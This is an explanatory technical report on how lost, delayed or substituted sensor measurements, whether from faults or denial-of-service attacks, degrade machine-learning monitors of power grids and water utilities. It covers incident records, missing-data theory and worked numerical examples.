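# Lost and delayed measurements in machine-learning monitors of critical infrastructure: effects, detection and compensation

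## How measurements reach a learned monitor and how the flow is interrupted

Power grids, water works and similar systems are too spread out to watch directly, so operators rely on measurements, such as the voltage in a substation or the level in a tank. Instruments send these measurements to a control centre, some every few seconds and some many times a second, and software there uses them to work out the state of the system. Engineers used to write all of that software from physical equations and fixed alarm limits. Utilities and researchers now add learned monitors, which are models trained on data to classify, estimate or forecast the state of a physical system from its measurements.

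Such a model depends on a steady flow of measurements, which sometimes stops. The cause is often an ordinary fault, such as a broken cable or a hung firewall. Sometimes it is denial of service (DoS), a deliberate act that keeps data or a service from those who need it, here by stopping or delaying measurements. Other software usually substitutes values for the missing measurements before the model runs, so the model seldom stops and returns an answer that looks like any other.

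### What learned monitors do

Much of the research on power grids concerns classifying events (for example, whether a voltage dip came from a short circuit, a lost generator or a switching operation) and locating them. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) surveys dozens of models for this. One is a neural network that located the faulted line in two standard test grids, of 39 and 68 buses (nodes where lines meet), using voltages from only 7% of the buses. Another classifies events from windows of 30 samples taken by five sensors, and needs about 0.09 seconds per window. Some models also try to tell physical faults from attacks. One of these, a decision tree that updates itself as new data arrive, separated normal from anomalous events with more than 98% accuracy on a synthetic dataset that mixed short circuits with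 forged and replayed commands.

Trained models are also used for security assessment. Power engineers call a grid secure if it would survive the sudden loss of a line or a generator. Checking this by simulation takes time, but a trained model can give a quick approximate estimate from the present measurements. Other models do part of the work of the state estimator, the software that computes the grid's most likely state from a network model and the available measurements. Forecasting models predict demand, or the output of wind and solar farms, from minutes to days ahead, and operators use those predictions to schedule power stations. In water plants, the usual task is anomaly detection, in which the model learns how levels, flows and pump states normally move together and raises an alarm when they stop doing so.

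A gap affects some of these jobs more than others. A forecast of tomorrow's demand can still be made without a few minutes of readings. An event classifier with a 30-sample window, fed 30 samples a second, covers only one second of data at a time, so a one-second gap can remove the whole event.

### From the sensor to the model

Most measurements travel by SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects field measurements and sends commands. A sensor produces a small electrical signal. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a rugged computer at the site, converts the signal into a number and sends it over a communication link to the control centre. There a SCADA server stores the number and passes it to the operators' screens and to other programs, including the learned monitor. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes this arrangement at Polish wind and solar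 farms. The RTU sits in an unmanned substation where the farm connects to the grid, and a primary and a backup link connect it to the regional grid company's SCADA.

Water utilities use much the same chain, though programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers that also run the pumps and valves) often do the RTU's work. The chain can be long even in a small community. Alpena Township in Michigan, with about 9,100 residents, monitors its wells, pumps, tanks and sewer stations through an outside company's cloud platform, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*. A tank reading there has to pass through equipment the township does not run before anyone in the township can see it remotely.

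Large grids have a second, much faster route. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) is a grid sensor that reports time-stamped voltage and current phasors, typically 30 to 60 times a second. A phasor is a pair of numbers, the size of the alternating wave and its phase angle, which is the wave's position within its cycle. *A Survey of Denial-of-Service Attacks and Solutions in the Smart Grid* (Huseinović, Mrdović and colleagues, 2020) puts the interval between ordinary SCADA readings at two to four seconds; *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area* gives four to six. The PMU filters the incoming signal, digitises it, computes the phasor and stamps the result with time from a GPS clock. This common clock matters as much as the speed, because it lets software compare phase angles measured at the same instant hundreds of kilometres apart. The differences between the angles show directly how strongly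 power is being driven across the network.

That comparison needs all the values for one instant side by side. A computer called a data concentrator gathers measurements from many devices, aligns them by time stamp and passes them on. The current standard (IEEE, 2019) defines the concentrator as a set of functions, so it need not be a separate machine. PMUs usually report to a local concentrator, and several local concentrators report to a regional one. El Mrabet and Ranganathan count more than 2,500 PMUs in North America, which produce roughly 1.5 terabytes a month.

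After the last concentrator, another program prepares the model's input. It selects the channels the model was trained on, rescales them and cuts them into windows of fixed length. Most models expect a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, so if a sensor sends no data, the program still has to put something in its slot.

Measurements can go missing at any of these handoffs, even without an attacker. Martin (2015), in *Synchrophasor Starter Kit*, a tutorial for the North American Synchrophasor Initiative, lists among the causes links with too little capacity, routing errors, overloaded concentrators and failed equipment or programs. Martin thought inadequate communication was probably the biggest problem, followed by faulty clocks.

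### Loss, delay, reordering and staleness

People in the field often use "missing data" for several different problems. A measurement is lost if it never arrives and delayed if it arrives later than usual. Measurements are reordered if a newer one arrives before an older one, in which case a program that always uses the latest arrival replaces the newer value with the older one. The age of a measurement is the time since the value now in use was measured, and an old value is called stale. Loss, delay and reordering can all lead to stale values. If a tank's level is measured and sent at noon and the next readings are lost, a program still using the noon value at ten past is working with a level ten minutes old, though the screen may look normal.

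Lost and reordered packets can sometimes be treated as longer delays. *Simplified Stability Assessment of Power Systems with Variable-Delay Wide-Area Damping Control* (2022) studies a controller that combines signals from two PMUs to damp slow power swings across a grid. The concentrator keeps only the latest sample if packets arrive out of order, and the controller holds each combined value until it has a newer matching pair. In the paper's example, the first combined value stays in use until the sixth time step because a partner sample is missing in between. One mathematical treatment can cover loss, reordering and delay because the controller uses only the newest value. Loss is a bigger problem for a classifier that looks for the shape of a disturbance, since later samples do not fill the gap left by a lost one.

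Describing the amount of loss also takes two numbers. *PMU Data Feature Considerations for Realistic, Synthetic Data Generation* (2019) uses a drop-out rate, which gives the packets lost over a period, and a maximum gap size, the longest unbroken run of time points without data. Suppose a PMU sends 30 samples a second for half an hour, and 1% of the 54,000 samples go missing. If the 540 lost samples are scattered, each gap may last a thirtieth of a second, but if they are consecutive, no data arrives for 18 seconds. Engineers call a long run of losses burst loss, and one should expect it when a link or a firewall fails, or when somebody blocks the link.

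Some data loss is routine. In half an hour of field recordings examined in the same paper, 47 PMUs (38% of the total) had at least one missing value, and some were missing more than 2% of their samples. A learned monitor fed from such a network will therefore receive incomplete data even in normal operation.

### How a waiting time turns a late value into a missing one

A concentrator waits a set time for the measurements that share a time stamp, forwards those it has, and discards any that arrive later. If it waited for every PMU, one slow unit in twenty would delay the data from the other nineteen. A late value therefore never reaches the model, even when it was measured correctly and crossed the network intact. *A Survey on Synchrophasor Data Quality and Cybersecurity Challenges* (2018) notes that delayed streams appear missing or incomplete to applications in general.

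The timer starts either at the instant given in the time stamp (an absolute wait) or when the first measurement with that time stamp arrives (a relative wait). IEEE's 2019 standard requires both policies, according to Pourramezan, Karimi and colleagues (2020), who worked out how to choose waiting times across a hierarchy of concentrators.

*Towards an Efficient Simulation Approach for Transmission Systems with ICT Infrastructures* (2023) has a convenient set of numbers. In its simulated 39-bus grid every bus carries a PMU that sends 30 samples a second. Four local concentrators collect them and pass them to a central one, and each concentrator has a relative wait of at most 100 milliseconds, about three reporting intervals. Take three PMUs that report to one local concentrator under these rules, with arrival times invented for illustration:

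- PMU A's value arrives 25 milliseconds after the measurement and starts the timer, which will run out at 125.
- PMU B's value arrives at 40 milliseconds, in good time.
- PMU C's value arrives at 130 milliseconds, and the concentrator discards it.

C missed the deadline by five milliseconds. If A's packet had arrived ten milliseconds later, the timer would have run until 135 and C would have been in time. Under a relative wait, whether a value counts as missing therefore depends partly on how fast the other sensors are, and speeding up A's link can cause C's value to be counted as missing.

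The second level can make it worse. The local concentrator, having waited for C, sends its set at 125 milliseconds. If another region's complete set reached the central concentrator at 45, the central timer expires at 145. If the first region's set takes 25 milliseconds to travel, it arrives at 150 and the central concentrator discards all of it, including the values from A and B that were on time, so one slow sensor causes the loss of its whole region's data for that instant. Ordinary packet loss between concentrators has the same effect, because a single packet carries the measurements of many devices.

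Longer waits reduce this kind of loss but make every value older. The 2018 survey lists a longer wait as a remedy for incomplete data, along with network protocols that resend lost packets "at the cost of timeliness", and suggests more lenient limits for uses that are not critical. A forecaster could accept a second's delay to get complete data, while a controller that damps power swings could not. The survey's advice seems reasonable, but one concentrator often serves several applications, so a waiting time chosen for one also affects how many gaps appear in the others' data. An attacker or an overloaded link that only delays packets beyond the waiting time can produce the same empty cells at the model as an outright cut.

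### What stands in for an absent value

Concentrators, databases and the programs that prepare inputs fill empty cells in different ways. The 2019 paper on synthetic PMU data lists the empty marker NaN ("not a number") and the arbitrary values 9999 and −9999 as fillers in use. Other programs write zero. SCADA displays commonly keep showing the latest value they have, which engineers call last-value hold. Software that works with stored data often interpolates, drawing a line between the last value before the gap and the first one after it.

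An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a fault briefly pulls down the voltage at a bus, so that five successive measurements, as fractions of the normal value, are 1.00, 1.00, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.98. The third and fourth measurements then go missing, perhaps because the same fault disturbed the communication equipment.

| Convention | Values in place of 0.70 and 0.72 | What a model receives |
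|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | A complete collapse of voltage |
| Large filler | 9999, 9999 | An impossible number, which can swamp every other input |
| Empty marker | NaN, NaN | Nothing it can calculate with; the result is usually NaN as well, unless earlier software replaces the marker |
| Last-value hold | 1.00, 1.00 | A normal voltage and no fault |
| Interpolation | 0.993, 0.987 | A slight sag, far too small to look like a fault |

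Of these, the empty marker shows most clearly that a measurement is missing, but it is also the one programmers are most tempted to remove, because it makes calculations fail. An absurd number like 9999 stands out if somebody looks at the data. Zero is easily mistaken for a real measurement because it is an ordinary reading in many channels. For example, a solar farm produces zero megawatts every night, and a pump that is off has zero flow. Last-value hold and interpolation give the most plausible numbers, and for slow quantities such as a reservoir level, these may be close to the truth for quite a while. But if something sudden happens during the gap, both methods remove the change that the monitor is meant to detect. El Mrabet and Ranganathan similarly criticize filling gaps with the channel's mean or median, which reduces the variation in the data and can delete a transient altogether.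 Interpolation also needs the next value, so a live system can use it only by waiting.

Filling in a missing measurement with an estimated value is called imputation, and there are far better methods than these simple conventions. The conventions matter because they are often applied upstream without the knowledge of whoever trained the model. A concentrator can mark the fillers it inserts. The standard PMU message includes a status field with the values, and El Mrabet and Ranganathan describe in their survey how a concentrator that inserts a filler sets this field to a code that may indicate invalid data. Such a code is a quality flag, which shows whether a measurement is valid, stale or substituted. They also warn that flags do not catch every bad value. Flags are useless if the program that builds the model's input copies the numbers and drops the flags.

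### Denial of service and falsified data

An attacker can also falsify measurements that still arrive on time and in the right format. Research on grid security has studied these attacks extensively. The most worrying falsified measurements are consistent with the physical laws of the network, so they pass the state estimator's usual checks for bad data. A DoS attack, by contrast, removes data without adding false data. El Mrabet and Ranganathan point out that an operator can notice a DoS attack from the loss of data, although the same attack may block the commands the operator would use to respond.

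Wrong values can also occur without an attacker. On 17 June 2021, incorrect SCADA values entered the software that schedules power stations in eastern Australia, according to the Australian Energy Market Operator's *Report on Manifestly Incorrect Input that affected dispatch* (2021). The operator later replaced the prices for the affected intervals, which ended between 12:15 and 12:30. The data had no gap that could have warned anyone.

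The literature does not always distinguish missing or late measurements from false ones. Huseinović and colleagues deliberately extend the term DoS to attacks that mislead the state estimator with corrupted data, because these too may leave people without electricity. The narrower meaning is more useful to operators of a learned monitor, since the defences differ. A defender can in principle detect a missing or old value from arrival times alone, without knowing the physics, but detecting a false value requires checking whether it is plausible. Substitution conventions blur this distinction at the model's input. If upstream software fills a gap with yesterday's normal-looking voltage and loses the flag, the model receives a false measurement, just as it would if an attacker had falsified the value.

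### Interruptions on record

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer-emergency teams, they damaged the farms' RTUs, and the regional grid companies could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely. The farms kept generating. The transmission operator saw no effect on the stability of the national grid, and analyses indicated that even losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid at the time. Restarting a damaged unit does not restore it, so a gap like this lasts until someone repairs or replaces the equipment. CERT Polska's report describes no learned monitor, but if one had been in use, filling the gap with zeros would have made 30 farms appear to shut down in the middle of a winter cold spell, and holding the last values would have made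 their output appear perfectly constant.

A milder case occurred in the western United States in March 2019, when someone outside a utility caused its firewalls to reboot repeatedly over about ten hours. Each reboot cut communication between field sites and the control centre for less than five minutes. A five-minute gap would lose 75 consecutive readings from each affected instrument at one SCADA reading every four seconds, or 9,000 from a PMU at 30 samples a second. A monitor would also have had to cope with data that repeatedly came back, looked normal for a while and disappeared again.

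NERC's *Firewall Failure After Time Limit Exceeded*, a short account that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation published in 2018 for other grid companies to learn from, describes an accidental failure. Because of an unknown limit in its software, a company's firewall stopped passing traffic after 213.5 days of continuous running, and the company lost communication with all of its RTUs at once. The problem was harder to locate at first because the SCADA software was working normally. Switching to the backup firewall didn't help, because it had been running for about as long and had the same fault. Communication returned after staff rebooted the backup and disabled the failed firewall's outside connection. The vendor had announced the problem about two months earlier in a blog post, which the company did not review as urgently as it did security bulletins.

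To operators in the control room, this accident would at first have looked much the same as the 2019 attack. In both cases, field sites stopped reporting while the central software kept working, and the problem turned out to be in a firewall. The accident was, if anything, more alarming, because it cut off everything at once and the backup failed too. The number of instruments that stop reporting is therefore a poor guide to whether an outage is deliberate.

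Other accidental gaps have lasted longer. A broken connection cut SCADA communication with a group of remote substations for 11 hours and 30 minutes, according to NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide*. On 24 January 2021, AEMO lost its SCADA system for around 55 minutes across every region of Australia's National Electricity Market. This system feeds both the software that monitors the grid and the software that dispatches power stations, according to AEMO's final report (2021). Any model that took its inputs from there would have lost them all at once, leaving no readings from neighbouring sensors with which to estimate the missing values.

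These cases show that blind spots occur in real infrastructure, for minutes or for most of a working day, and that an attack and a fault can produce the same one. None of the cases documents the failure of a learned model, but investigators may have missed one. They ask which equipment stopped and whether customers lost supply, and a classifier that kept reporting "normal" would leave little for them to find. For now, the evidence of harm to learned monitors has to come mostly from experiments and simulations.

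The incidents of 2026 have not changed this. The largest group hit American water utilities. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents from 27 July on, with loss of monitoring and control and, in some places, loss of water pressure and flooding, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). In Minnesota alone, the attackers targeted more than 30 water systems, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told customers to boil their water and ran their plants by hand. Alpena Township, by contrast, lost only the remote view, and its water and sewer service continued. The FBI and EPA observe that the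 damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, but they do not mention learned models.

Two other reports from 2026 also do not document lost or delayed measurements affecting a learned monitor. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack that month, on a heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. The attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but operators restored them quickly enough to keep the heat on. In Australia, a SCADA-related problem interrupted normal dispatch and pricing on 23 March 2026 and caused the New South Wales spot market to be suspended, according to a later notice on the page of WattClarity's *AEMO publishes Final Report on 24th January 2021* (2021). The notice does not specify whether measurements were missing, late or wrong, and it mentions no learned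 model.

The closest case to a documented model failure happened a year earlier. On 19 August 2025, a company that supplies output forecasts for Australian wind and solar plants submitted forecasts of 0 megawatts for many units that were in fact producing, according to WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*. The dispatch software accepted the zeros and scheduled other power stations to cover demand, so the grid had more generation than it needed and its frequency rose. WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* (2025) reports that the spike lasted about 30 minutes. AEMO's quarterly review, quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event*, traced the event to an error at a single forecasting provider. These descriptions don't establish whether a learned model produced the zeros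 or whether missing inputs caused them, but they do show that plausible zeros from one supplier reached the dispatch of a national grid and that nothing stopped them in time.

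## Why missing or late inputs change a model's output

Training sets a model's weights to suit the data available at the time, and the weights stay the same when some of those data stop arriving. The value substituted for a lost reading may be wrong. A less obvious problem is that the weights on the remaining sensors may also be wrong, because training set them for use alongside the lost one. Most of the theory concerns this second problem.

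### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians use Donald Rubin's 1976 scheme to classify missing data by what the gaps depend on. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse et al., 2019) restates the scheme for prediction. Let X be the complete set of measurements and M the mask, an extra input that marks each measurement as missing (1) or present (0).

- Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the mask is independent of the measurements, so that P(M | X) = P(M). A noisy radio link that drops one packet in a hundred, whatever the packets contain, leaves gaps like this.
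- Data are missing at random (MAR) if the mask depends only on values that did arrive, so that P(M | X) = P(M | X observed). An example is a link that fails more often in hot weather, at a site where the thermometer always reports.
- Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the mask depends on the missing values themselves. If short circuits disturb the communication equipment, the lowest voltages are also the likeliest to go missing.

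The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because MAR gaps can follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded data explain it. Statisticians call MCAR and MAR gaps "ignorable" because they can often estimate what they need without modelling how the gaps arose. MNAR gaps do require such a model, and Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) note in *Prediction with Missing Data* that its validity is impossible to assess in practice. Engineers may be a little better off than the medical statisticians who wrote much of this literature, because they can sometimes find out from a network log why a packet failed to arrive.

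### What a denial of service changes

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, study models that are trained under one pattern of missing data and used under another. They define missingness shift as a change in the process that produces the mask, while the joint distribution of the complete measurements X and the target Y stays the same. The physical system therefore behaves as before, but its measurements are reported differently.

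Such shifts happen without any attacker. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a year of road-traffic speeds in which 37% of values were missing from January to June but 23% from July to December, possibly because the operator installed more and better sensors. A DoS attack causes a more drastic shift. A monitor may have trained on data with 1% of samples missing, scattered over all sensors, and then lose every sensor at one station for ten minutes. The loss rate, the length of the gaps and the combination of sensors that go missing together have all changed. Even at the same rate, scattered and burst losses give a classifier different inputs, and *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing a classifier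 under the wrong pattern reduces accuracy.

The gaps caused by a DoS can fall into any of Rubin's classes. They are MCAR if the blocking is unrelated to the state of the grid, MAR if it coincides with a heat wave that other instruments record, and MNAR if it coincides with a disturbance that only the blocked sensors would have shown. A defender cannot rule out the last case. An attacker who also shuts down equipment, as happened at the Polish heat and power plant in December 2025, changes the physical relationships too. This violates the other half of the definition, and the results below then no longer apply as stated.

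### A worked example with two sensors

Zhou and colleagues use a small example with general constants to show how badly a model can do when it loses one input. The numbers here are one choice of values for those constants.

Sensor 1 measures X1, which has mean zero and variance 1. Sensor 2 measures X2 = −3·X1 + A, and the quantity to predict is Y = 3·X1 + X2 + B. A and B are independent noises, also with mean zero and variance 1. Substituting X2 into the formula for Y gives

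Y = 3·X1 − 3·X1 + A + B = A + B.

X1, a large swing that appears upside down in sensor 2, has cancelled out. The model needs sensor 1 only to remove that swing, just as noise-cancelling headphones need a microphone to pick up the noise.

| Situation | Prediction | Error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors work | 3·X1 + X2 | B | 1 |
| X1 is lost and read as zero | X2 | 3·X1 + B | 9 + 1 = 10 |
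| Always guess the mean | 0 | A + B | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Best predictor from X2 alone | 0.1·X2 | A + B − 0.1·X2 | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 |

The first three rows follow from the rule that variances of independent terms add, with 3·X1 contributing 3² = 9. For the last row, the best slope is the covariance of X2 and Y divided by the variance of X2. Only A appears in both X2 = −3·X1 + A and Y = A + B, so their covariance is 1. The variance of X2 is 9 + 1 = 10, so the slope is 0.1. Using it removes 1²/10 = 0.1 from the variance of Y, leaving 1.9.

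With one healthy sensor, the model does five times worse than always predicting zero. The error comes from the weight on the healthy sensor, which is still 1 but should now be 0.1. The filler value of zero adds no bias, because it is exactly the average of X1.

Zhou and colleagues say that the old predictor can do arbitrarily worse than guessing the mean. If the weight on X1 is b, the weight on X2 is 1 and the swing still cancels, the error after the loss is b² + 1, which has no upper limit as b grows, while guessing the mean still gives an error of 2. With b = 30, the old predictor's error is 901.

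The example is deliberately harsh and depends on strong cancellation between the sensors. Many models will lose much less, but cancellation is common in infrastructure. A leak detector subtracts the flow out of a pipe from the flow in, and a grid monitor subtracts one phase angle from another. If the outflow meter's reading is replaced with zero, the entire inflow looks like a leak.

### What a mask can and cannot fix

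Suppose the model also receives the mask m for sensor 1. The best predictor is then 3·X1 + X2 when m = 0 and 0.1·X2 when m = 1. With zero as the filler, one formula covers both cases:

prediction = 3·X1 + X2 − 0.9·m·X2.

The last term multiplies the mask by a measurement, so no fixed set of weights on X1, X2 and m can reproduce it. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, 2020) showed that the best predictor from incomplete data is generally not linear, even when the target is a linear function of the complete data. For normally distributed data, the best predictor contains products of measurements and mask entries.

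Zhou and colleagues prove that, with the mask as an input, the best predictor stays the same under missingness shift if the gaps are independent of the measurements or depend only on measurements that always arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Y given the visible values and the mask is a fraction, and under this condition the probability of the mask is a factor in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Losses that are independent of the measurements leave the same mix of cases whether they occur 1% of the time or 60%, so in the two-sensor example the formula above is right at either rate. The average error rises from about 1.01 to 1.54 because the model has to work from X2 alone more often, but no other predictor would do better.

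Without the mask, a zero in a signal such as solar output or pump flow may be a real reading or a filler, and the best way to treat it depends on how common fillers are. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in the records of a healthcare provider, which marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, in a region where the true figure was at least 75.7%. Most of the zeros presumably meant that nobody had recorded the vaccination. If the provider had added a question about vaccination to its intake form, a larger share of the zeros would have meant that the patient was unvaccinated. Zhou and colleagues estimate the change in the loss rate from the share of nonzero readings and use it to correct linear models. The correction worked well on synthetic data, but between two real hospitals it did worse than using the model unchanged, probably because the hospitals differed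 in much more than their missing data.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for MCAR and MAR gaps generally. *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guarantee holds only if the gaps are ignorable both in training and in use. Otherwise the mask carries information whose meaning can change. Catoire and colleagues describe trauma patients who cannot tell the hospital which drugs they take because of a brain injury. A model that uses the missing answer as a sign of injury predicts better, until staff start getting the answer from pharmacy records.

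In an invented power-grid example, faults occur in 2% of time windows, and the link to a station fails in 20% of the windows with a fault and 1% of the others. Of all windows, 0.4% then have both a fault and a failed link, and 0.98% have a failed link but no fault, so a missing reading means a 29% chance of a fault (0.4 divided by 1.38). A model trained on such data will learn to treat a missing reading as a sign of a fault. If someone then blocks the link regardless of the state of the grid, the true chance of a fault is only 2%, and the model overstates it more than fourteenfold.

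Catoire and colleagues point out that letting a model use information about which inputs are missing improves its predictions while the causes of missingness stay the same, but that a change in those causes can cancel the gain. Rockenschaub and colleagues found in experiments that ignoring the mask, which marks the missing inputs, helped most where the gaps had been highly informative. Those are also the cases where a designer would be most tempted to use it. For a monitor that has to keep working under attack, the cautious choice seems to be to use the mask to select the model's weights, while keeping the model from learning to associate missing inputs with problems as far as possible.

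Even when losses are perfectly blind, the probability of the mask cancels only if it is above zero in training. In Zhou and colleagues' example, sensor 1 never failed during training. Adding a mask to that model would not help, because m would be 0 in every training record and the model could not learn the factor −0.9 from the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that a model can match the best predictor perfectly on the masks it trained on and still fail on others. With d sensors there are 2^d possible masks, more than a million for 20 sensors, so most will never occur in training. Josse and colleagues therefore advise treating new patterns as a change of distribution that needs its own methods. Designers can delete readings on purpose during training to cover more patterns, but the guarantee does not cover patterns they leave out.

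### Filling the gap first and predicting afterwards

Most existing systems fill the gaps and then run an ordinary model on the completed data. Whether this can work depends on when the filling starts.

A model trained on complete data can give the wrong prediction when a missing input is replaced with its average. In an example from Josse and colleagues, X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is X² plus noise. When X is missing, the best prediction is the average of X², which is 1/3, but putting the average of X into the model gives (1/2)² = 1/4. The result is too low even though the average is the best single guess of X, because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. The heating of a power line grows with the square of the current, so a model that receives the average current would underestimate the average heating in the same way. Josse and colleagues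 prove that, under MAR, drawing many plausible values of X, running the model on each and averaging the answers avoids the error.

A model does much better if gaps are filled the same way in training and in use. Josse and colleagues proved that even filling them with a constant works if only one input has gaps, the gaps are ignorable, the learning method is flexible enough and the training data are unlimited. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) extended this in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* to almost every way of filling gaps, any number of incomplete inputs and all three kinds of missingness, including MNAR.

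The result has a geometric explanation. Three measurements can be treated as a point in space. If the third is missing and always replaced by 5, all such points lie on one plane. If two are missing and each is replaced by a constant, the points lie on a line. A flexible enough model can tell from a point's position which measurements were missing and apply a different rule there, so the filler in effect acts as a mask. The word "almost" is needed because some fillers put two patterns of missing measurements in the same place.

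The guarantee is limited because the best rule may jump abruptly from one sheet to the next, and a model may need an enormous amount of data to learn the jumps. Le Morvan and colleagues also show that combining the best possible imputation with the best possible complete-data model is not optimal in general. The extra error is small if the model's response is nearly linear over the range of plausible missing values, but it can be large if the response curves sharply where the missing value is uncertain. An alarm threshold is about the sharpest bend in a monitor's response, so filled-in data will probably do the most harm when there is uncertainty near the threshold.

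Linear models are an exception, and the two-sensor example shows why. The best estimate of X1 from X2 is −0.3·X2. Given this estimate, the original model outputs 3·(−0.3·X2) + X2 = 0.1·X2, which is the best predictor from X2 alone. Imputing X1 from X2 would have reduced the error from 10 to 1.9 without retraining.

None of these theorems covers a change in the pattern of gaps. Josse and colleagues assume that missingness is the same in training and use, and a DoS attack breaks that assumption. So does a software update that fills gaps with the last received value instead of zero, because the model learned special rules for zero-filled points that no longer occur. Imputation models can also be affected by differences between the data they learn from and the data they must estimate. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (Shannon, Liu and Reluga, 2026) shows that many leading methods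 learn from the values that arrived without correcting for how these differ from the complete data. When gaps depend on the data, this makes the estimates less accurate than they could be, although the paper's proposed correction reduced the typical error by only 3% on average in simulations.

### Stale values and the phase-angle error

The error in a stale value is roughly the quantity's rate of change multiplied by the value's age. If the level in a tank rises by 2 centimetres a minute, a ten-minute-old reading is 20 centimetres too low, which may not matter. Phase angles change much faster, so even a short delay can matter.

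A PMU reports the angle of the local voltage wave relative to a reference wave at exactly the nominal frequency, 50 or 60 Hz. If the grid runs 0.05 Hz fast, its wave gains 0.05 of a cycle, or 18 degrees, on the reference every second. Angles everywhere on the grid advance together, so the differences between them, which indicate the power flow, stay the same.

Suppose the voltage angle is 40 degrees at bus A and 30 at bus B. The difference is 10 degrees, and power flows from A to B. One second later the angles are 58 and 48 degrees, so the difference and the flow are unchanged. If A's new value is lost and the software holds the old one, the model receives 40 and 48, a difference of −8 degrees, and the power seems to have reversed. If B's value is held instead, the model receives 58 and 30, a difference of 28 degrees. The flow along a simple line is proportional to the sine of the difference,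 so it would seem to be 2.7 times its actual value.

If both values are lost and held, the difference is still 10 degrees and the answer is right. Losing one sensor is therefore worse here than losing two, at least while the flow stays constant. The error is also zero when the grid is exactly at nominal frequency, so a test run close to that frequency might not reveal it. At 30 samples a second, one lost sample causes an error of only 0.6 degrees. In a longer gap, the error grows steadily until data return, then drops to zero in a single jump. A classifier may mistake that jump for a switching event.

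The effect of an angle error depends on the application. *PMU Data Quality* (Miller, Silverstein and colleagues, 2017) cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study in which the effect was greatest for dynamic line rating, which calculates how much current a line can carry under present conditions.

Late inputs have a less dramatic effect on forecasting models. If a model was trained to predict ten minutes ahead from fresh data but receives data that is five minutes old, it has to predict fifteen minutes ahead with weights trained for ten.

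### How an error spreads through the model

A bad sample usually affects more than one output. Many classifiers work on a sliding window, so the sample affects every output until the window has moved past it, and none after that. With a 30-sample window that advances one sample at a time, one bad sample affects 30 successive outputs, and a gap of 15 samples affects 44 (15 + 30 − 1).

Some software rescales each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so one wrong value can distort all the others. If the filler 9999 replaces one of 30 voltages close to 1.00, the standard deviation becomes about 1,795. A real dip from 1.00 to 0.70 elsewhere in the window then shrinks to less than 0.0002 standard deviations, which hides it even though it was recorded correctly.

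Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM and the GRU, carry an internal state from one time step to the next instead of using a fixed window. Each input updates that state, so an error caused by missing data can persist after the data return. In a simple example, the new state is 0.9 times the old state plus 0.1 times the input. If the true input is always 1, the state settles at 1. If ten samples are lost and read as zero, the state falls to 0.35. Once data return, the state takes another 25 samples to get back within 0.05 of the correct value, so the disturbance lasts three and a half times as long as the gap.

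Control theorists have worked out when such errors must fade. They look for incremental input-to-state stability, which *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) defines by comparing two runs of the same network with different starting states and inputs. One run could use the true data and the other the filled data. The distance between their states must stay below the sum of two terms, one that depends on their initial distance and shrinks to zero over time, and one that depends on the largest difference between the inputs. During an outage, filled values close to the true ones therefore keep the state close to its true value. After the data return, the inputs agree again and the remaining error dies out. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) likewise describes how the state eventually depends only on the input, however wrong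 it was at the start.

Not every trained network has this property. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for LSTMs, which designers can check from the trained weights, but it assumes inputs within a fixed range, and a filler of 9999 would probably fall outside it. They can also impose such conditions during training. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) calls the conditions for GRUs conservative because they rest on worst-case bounds, so a network that fails the check may still recover. Even if the error in the state fades, the classifier may already have missed the event.

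In a graph neural network, errors spread between neighbouring parts of the grid. The model represents the grid as points joined by links, and in each layer every point combines its own information with that of its neighbours, so after K layers information has travelled K links. The state estimator in *Graph Neural Networks on Factor Graphs* (2023) represents measurements as separate points between the buses, so the estimate for a bus depends only on PMUs within K/2 buses of it, rounded up. With four layers, a lost PMU can affect estimates no more than two buses away.

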